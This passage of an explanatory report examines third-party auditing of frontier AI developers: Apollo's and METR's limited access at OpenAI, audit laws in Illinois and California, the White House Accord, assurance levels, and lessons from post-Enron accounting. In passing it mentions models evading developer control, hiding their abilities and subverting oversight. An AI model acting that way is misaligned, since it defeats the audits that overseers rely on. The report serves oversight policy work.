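The probability is about 89% with ten faulty environments but only 20% with one. A restricted assessment can therefore be good at finding widespread faults but poor at finding isolated ones. In practice, the sample isn't random, because OpenAI and Apollo negotiated which training to include, and faults may be concentrated in the training they left out.

METR's assignment apparently concerns the same training run. Two teams looking at the same material may notice things that one would miss, which should make their findings about that run more reliable. But neither would learn much about OpenAI's other training.

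Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, argued in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little for the claims it has to check. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. This is plausible, since Apollo declined in February to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

This time, readers could at least tell whether Apollo had looked for subversion and found none or had been unable to look. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. It has promised to list the questions it could not assess, and its agreement allows it to explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

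TechCrunch also contacted the other three evaluators, who either did not reply or declined to comment. Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating in December, and neither had given a date for the final report.

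## From voluntary testing to required audits

When Apollo complained in December that OpenAI was giving it too little access, no regulator could settle the dispute, because OpenAI was providing access voluntarily. American lawmakers have begun to require more outside scrutiny, but mainly of companies' conduct. The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not make outside testing a condition of releasing a model. Signatories to the European Code of Practice are expected to arrange such testing, with exceptions.

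### Six American rules compared

The state laws put most of their duties on "large frontier developers". In Illinois, this means a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

| Rule | Who it covers | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor may see | What becomes public | Penalty | Start |
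|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | No audit required | Not applicable | How far outside evaluators were involved | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit required | Not applicable | Developer's safety framework | Civil penalty | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Redacted audit report and a summary | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | January 2028 for audits |
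| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state approval to assess AI | Any client that wants an assessment | Not specified | State criteria for approval | Loss of approval | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Client | Not specified, but the auditor must report gaps | Auditor's registration details | Removal from the state registry | January 2029 |
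| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Company chooses; payment not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | September 2026 |

California's SB 53 addresses outside evaluators only through disclosure. By the time a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. This is still an improvement, since several developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had not mentioned outside testing at all.

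The legislature deliberately focused the law on the largest developers. In findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledged that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that this might require more legislation.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require audits either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws both expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, so an evaluator denied access by a developer could not sue for it under either law.

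### The Illinois audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's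 or user's control.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither organisation may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can forbid copying or taking notes. These restrictions protect secrets, but a strict ban on notes would make it hard to compare hundreds of records.

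The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must do so even if the report is unfavourable, which is a considerable change from the arrangements in earlier sections, where evaluators often needed the developer's permission to publish.

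The developer still makes the redactions. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it has to describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit. State officials can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. The law therefore doesn't clearly guarantee that anyone outside the company, except the auditor, will see the full text.

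The audit could indirectly enforce testing before release. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every major model before launch, then skips the test. The auditor should report this as a deviation, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. But if the developer promises only to consider outside tests where appropriate, the auditor may have nothing to report. The law requires the developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, but sets no minimum for the number of tests or the time and access testers get.

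The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. Bad publicity or a customer's reaction to a critical report would probably worry a developer more than the penalty.

The law requires the framework to address risks from internal deployment, meaning the developer's own use of its models. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so outside researchers may never see them.

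### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about who may assess AI systems. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors the state recognises as competent. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, says these organisations could test frontier models before release. A developer could invite one to do so, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire one, and its criteria refer to systems "in operation". McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary.

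An earlier version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to take part. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This might have persuaded many developers to pay for certification, but also to look for the least demanding certifier. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case, so developers have much less reason to seek a lenient certifier and much less reason to take part.

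SB 813 explicitly includes universities and non-profits among the organisations that could qualify for state recognition. A university team could use this recognition to show that it was competent and secure, which might spare it from proving this separately to each developer. But recognition would not give the team a right to access a model.

AB 1405 is stricter about auditors' conduct. From January 2029, auditors must join a public registry before selling or conducting audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The law probably wouldn't apply to a research group that only measured a model's abilities. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not check its own work or have a relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It must also list any gaps in its access. The audit report goes to the client,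 and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The law also restricts movement between companies and their auditors. Someone who had material responsibility at a company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they can take one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months. An auditor who hopes to work for the company might still hesitate to write a harsh report, even without discussing a job.

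The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the entire annual budget of the American government's testing centre.

### The White House Accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

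- controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This covers training as well as release, so an evaluator could begin work before launch. But the outside assessors review the company's controls, so a company could complete an assessment without letting outsiders test a new model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

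*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and according to Crowell & Moring, Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". The text mentions that lawmakers might later turn the steps into law. For now, OpenAI's four agreements with evaluators can count towards its commitment even though Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal models.

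A developer could not use the Accord to avoid the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a company follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the state has designated it and it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can range from a review of a few documents to months of unrestricted investigation. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see.

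| Level | Evidence the auditor needs | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides, mainly about a particular system | The most thorough existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a wider check of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
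| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence may include a model's internals, records of its training, decisions by managers, interviews with staff and records of how the company used its computers. If those records accounted for only 95% of the computing capacity of a very large data centre, the other 5% might be enough to train or run a model the auditor doesn't know about. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need some way to rule this out without trusting the company.

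METR's evaluation of GPT-5 fits AAL-1 fairly well because METR tested one model and relied on OpenAI's answers about how it was trained. METR's later work at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2 because it drew on interviews, internal models and company-wide data. OpenAI's four agreements are harder to place. Apollo gets deep access to training records but only within a narrow scope, so its work could give strong evidence about one training run but little about the company.

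The Illinois audit covers company-wide controls, as AAL-2 does, but the law doesn't specify how much the auditor must verify independently. An auditor who interviewed managers and read their policies might satisfy the law with less technical evidence than METR had for GPT-5.

Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would track changes between reviews. Illinois requires an audit only once a year. If an auditor finished in January and the developer rebuilt its monitoring system in March, the public might rely on an outdated report until the following year.

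### Financial auditing after Enron

Public companies in the United States have long paid outside accountants to audit their books. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious when Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it far more than the audit fee.

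Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The audited company still pays the auditor, but the act changed who hires and oversees the auditor. Only some of these remedies have a counterpart in AI.

| Remedy in financial auditing | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| A national board registers auditors, inspects their work and can punish them | Partial: California will register auditors and investigate complaints, but AB 1405 requires no routine inspections |
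| An auditor may not sell the same client certain other services, such as bookkeeping | Partial: AB 1405 forbids auditors to check their own work or have compromising business ties |
| The lead audit partner must step down after five years | None in the state laws or the Accord |
| Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client | None: California dropped its proposed waiting period |
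| Independent directors hire and supervise the auditor | Partial: under the Accord, independent directors receive the auditor's reports |
| The chief executive and finance chief personally certify the accounts | None: Illinois penalises false statements by the company, but requires no personal certification |

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It could set standards for AI auditors, subject to government approval, and withdraw auditors' accreditation. This would fill the largest gap. A registry that waits for complaints will rarely learn of a superficial audit, because the client has no reason to complain and the public sees too little to notice.

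Under California's AB 1405, a licensed accounting firm counts as meeting the independence rules if it follows its own profession's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against it. Accounting firms have experience with independence and documentation, but this doesn't help them recognise a model that is hiding its abilities. They would have to hire specialists or work with an organisation such as Apollo.

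The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants have detailed standards for recording a debt, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, as METR's Ajeya Cotra has pointed out. AI auditors also have far fewer potential clients, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but an AI auditor that offended two of these companies might lose much of its business.

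### Money and staff

METR avoids this dependence by refusing developers' money. Donors committed $71 million to it in 2026, roughly seven years of the American testing centre's budget. But METR still needs developers to give it access to their models and free use of them, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, so a developer could make its work very difficult by refusing. Donors also have their own interests, and the Illinois ban on financial interests between an auditor and a developer does not mention donors.

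Other evaluators, such as Accenture and Gray Swan, charge for their work. SB 813 allows payment at market rates as long as it doesn't depend on the results. This rule prevents an obvious bribe, but the hope of being hired again can influence an auditor just as much. The remaining safeguard is the auditor's reputation, which is a stronger safeguard if readers can tell good audits from bad ones.

Paid work may be necessary to get enough auditors. METR turned down work on GPT-5.5 because it lacked staff. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years. Five audits of that size each year would take ten person-years, which a large consulting firm could supply far more easily than today's non-profits. A compliance audit might need fewer technical specialists, but its staff would still need to know enough to challenge the developer's engineers.

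Many of the people who know enough to audit AI models have worked for a developer. Beth Barnes left OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage worked there when it released GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. In such a small field, a long wait would exclude some of the best candidates, and someone who gave up a developer's salary might be unwilling to be barred from returning. California's 12-month wait is a reasonable compromise for people leaving a developer, but I see less reason to let auditors join a client immediately after finishing its audit.

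### Capture and box-ticking

Critics doubt that required audits would reveal much. During the Illinois debate, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then amended the bill to clarify who could conduct audits, and Curran became a co-sponsor. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. In California, the Business Software Alliance, another industry group, warned that audits were costly and the field was still developing, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

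The subjectivity gives auditors discretion, which they could use to be lenient and keep a client. If lawmakers replace that discretion with a checklist, an auditor may confirm that a policy exists and a manager signed it without asking whether it works. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, also warn that it could become a checkbox exercise. A favourable report would then be worse than none, because customers and legislators might stop looking for problems.

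Auditors are more likely to be lenient when the developer chooses them. Illinois requires an audit every year but doesn't require developers to keep the same auditor or explain a change, so a developer that disliked one report could hire someone else for the next. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to discourage this.

With voluntary access, by contrast, the evaluators may be excellent, but the developer can stop inviting them. In METR's spring exercise, a company could withdraw without the public finding out, and the British institute reportedly lost early access to some models because of a White House request. Under the Illinois law, a large developer can replace its auditor but can't lawfully go without one. This modest guarantee would have been useful in all of these cases.

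Audits of a developer's conduct and tests of its models find different things, so neither can fully replace the other. But a developer facing a required audit may spend less time on voluntary tests. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring developers' frameworks to include a minimum amount of outside testing, which the auditor would then check.

### Assigned auditors and pooled funding

A regulator could weaken the developer's influence by choosing the auditor itself, so that the auditor wouldn't need to please the developer to be hired again. The regulator might keep a list of qualified organisations, assign one to each developer for a fixed number of years, and then rotate them. California's list of recognised verifiers could be used this way, although SB 813 doesn't provide for it.

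A shared fund could pay for audits. Anthropic has said that governments or such a fund should eventually pay for embedded evaluation. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law. Legislators could extend that charge to cover audits, with the state paying the auditors.

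Pooling audit fees and assigning auditors work best together. If companies paid into a fund but still chose their auditors, an auditor would have the same reason to be lenient. If a regulator assigned auditors but each company paid its own, the company could dispute the bill or press for a narrower and cheaper audit.

Both would give more power to the regulator, which may have its own reasons to avoid bad news. The White House reportedly stopped its own testing centre from publishing results, and a government could also assign a timid auditor. An independent board with fixed terms and published reasons for its choices would be harder to influence. Social Science One had a similar arrangement without a government, with foundations supplying the money and academics choosing the researchers.

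An assigned auditor might also get less help from a company's staff. Anthropic's staff explained their work to METR partly because the company had invited METR in. A law can require a company to hand over documents, but it is much harder to make engineers mention documents the auditor didn't know to request.
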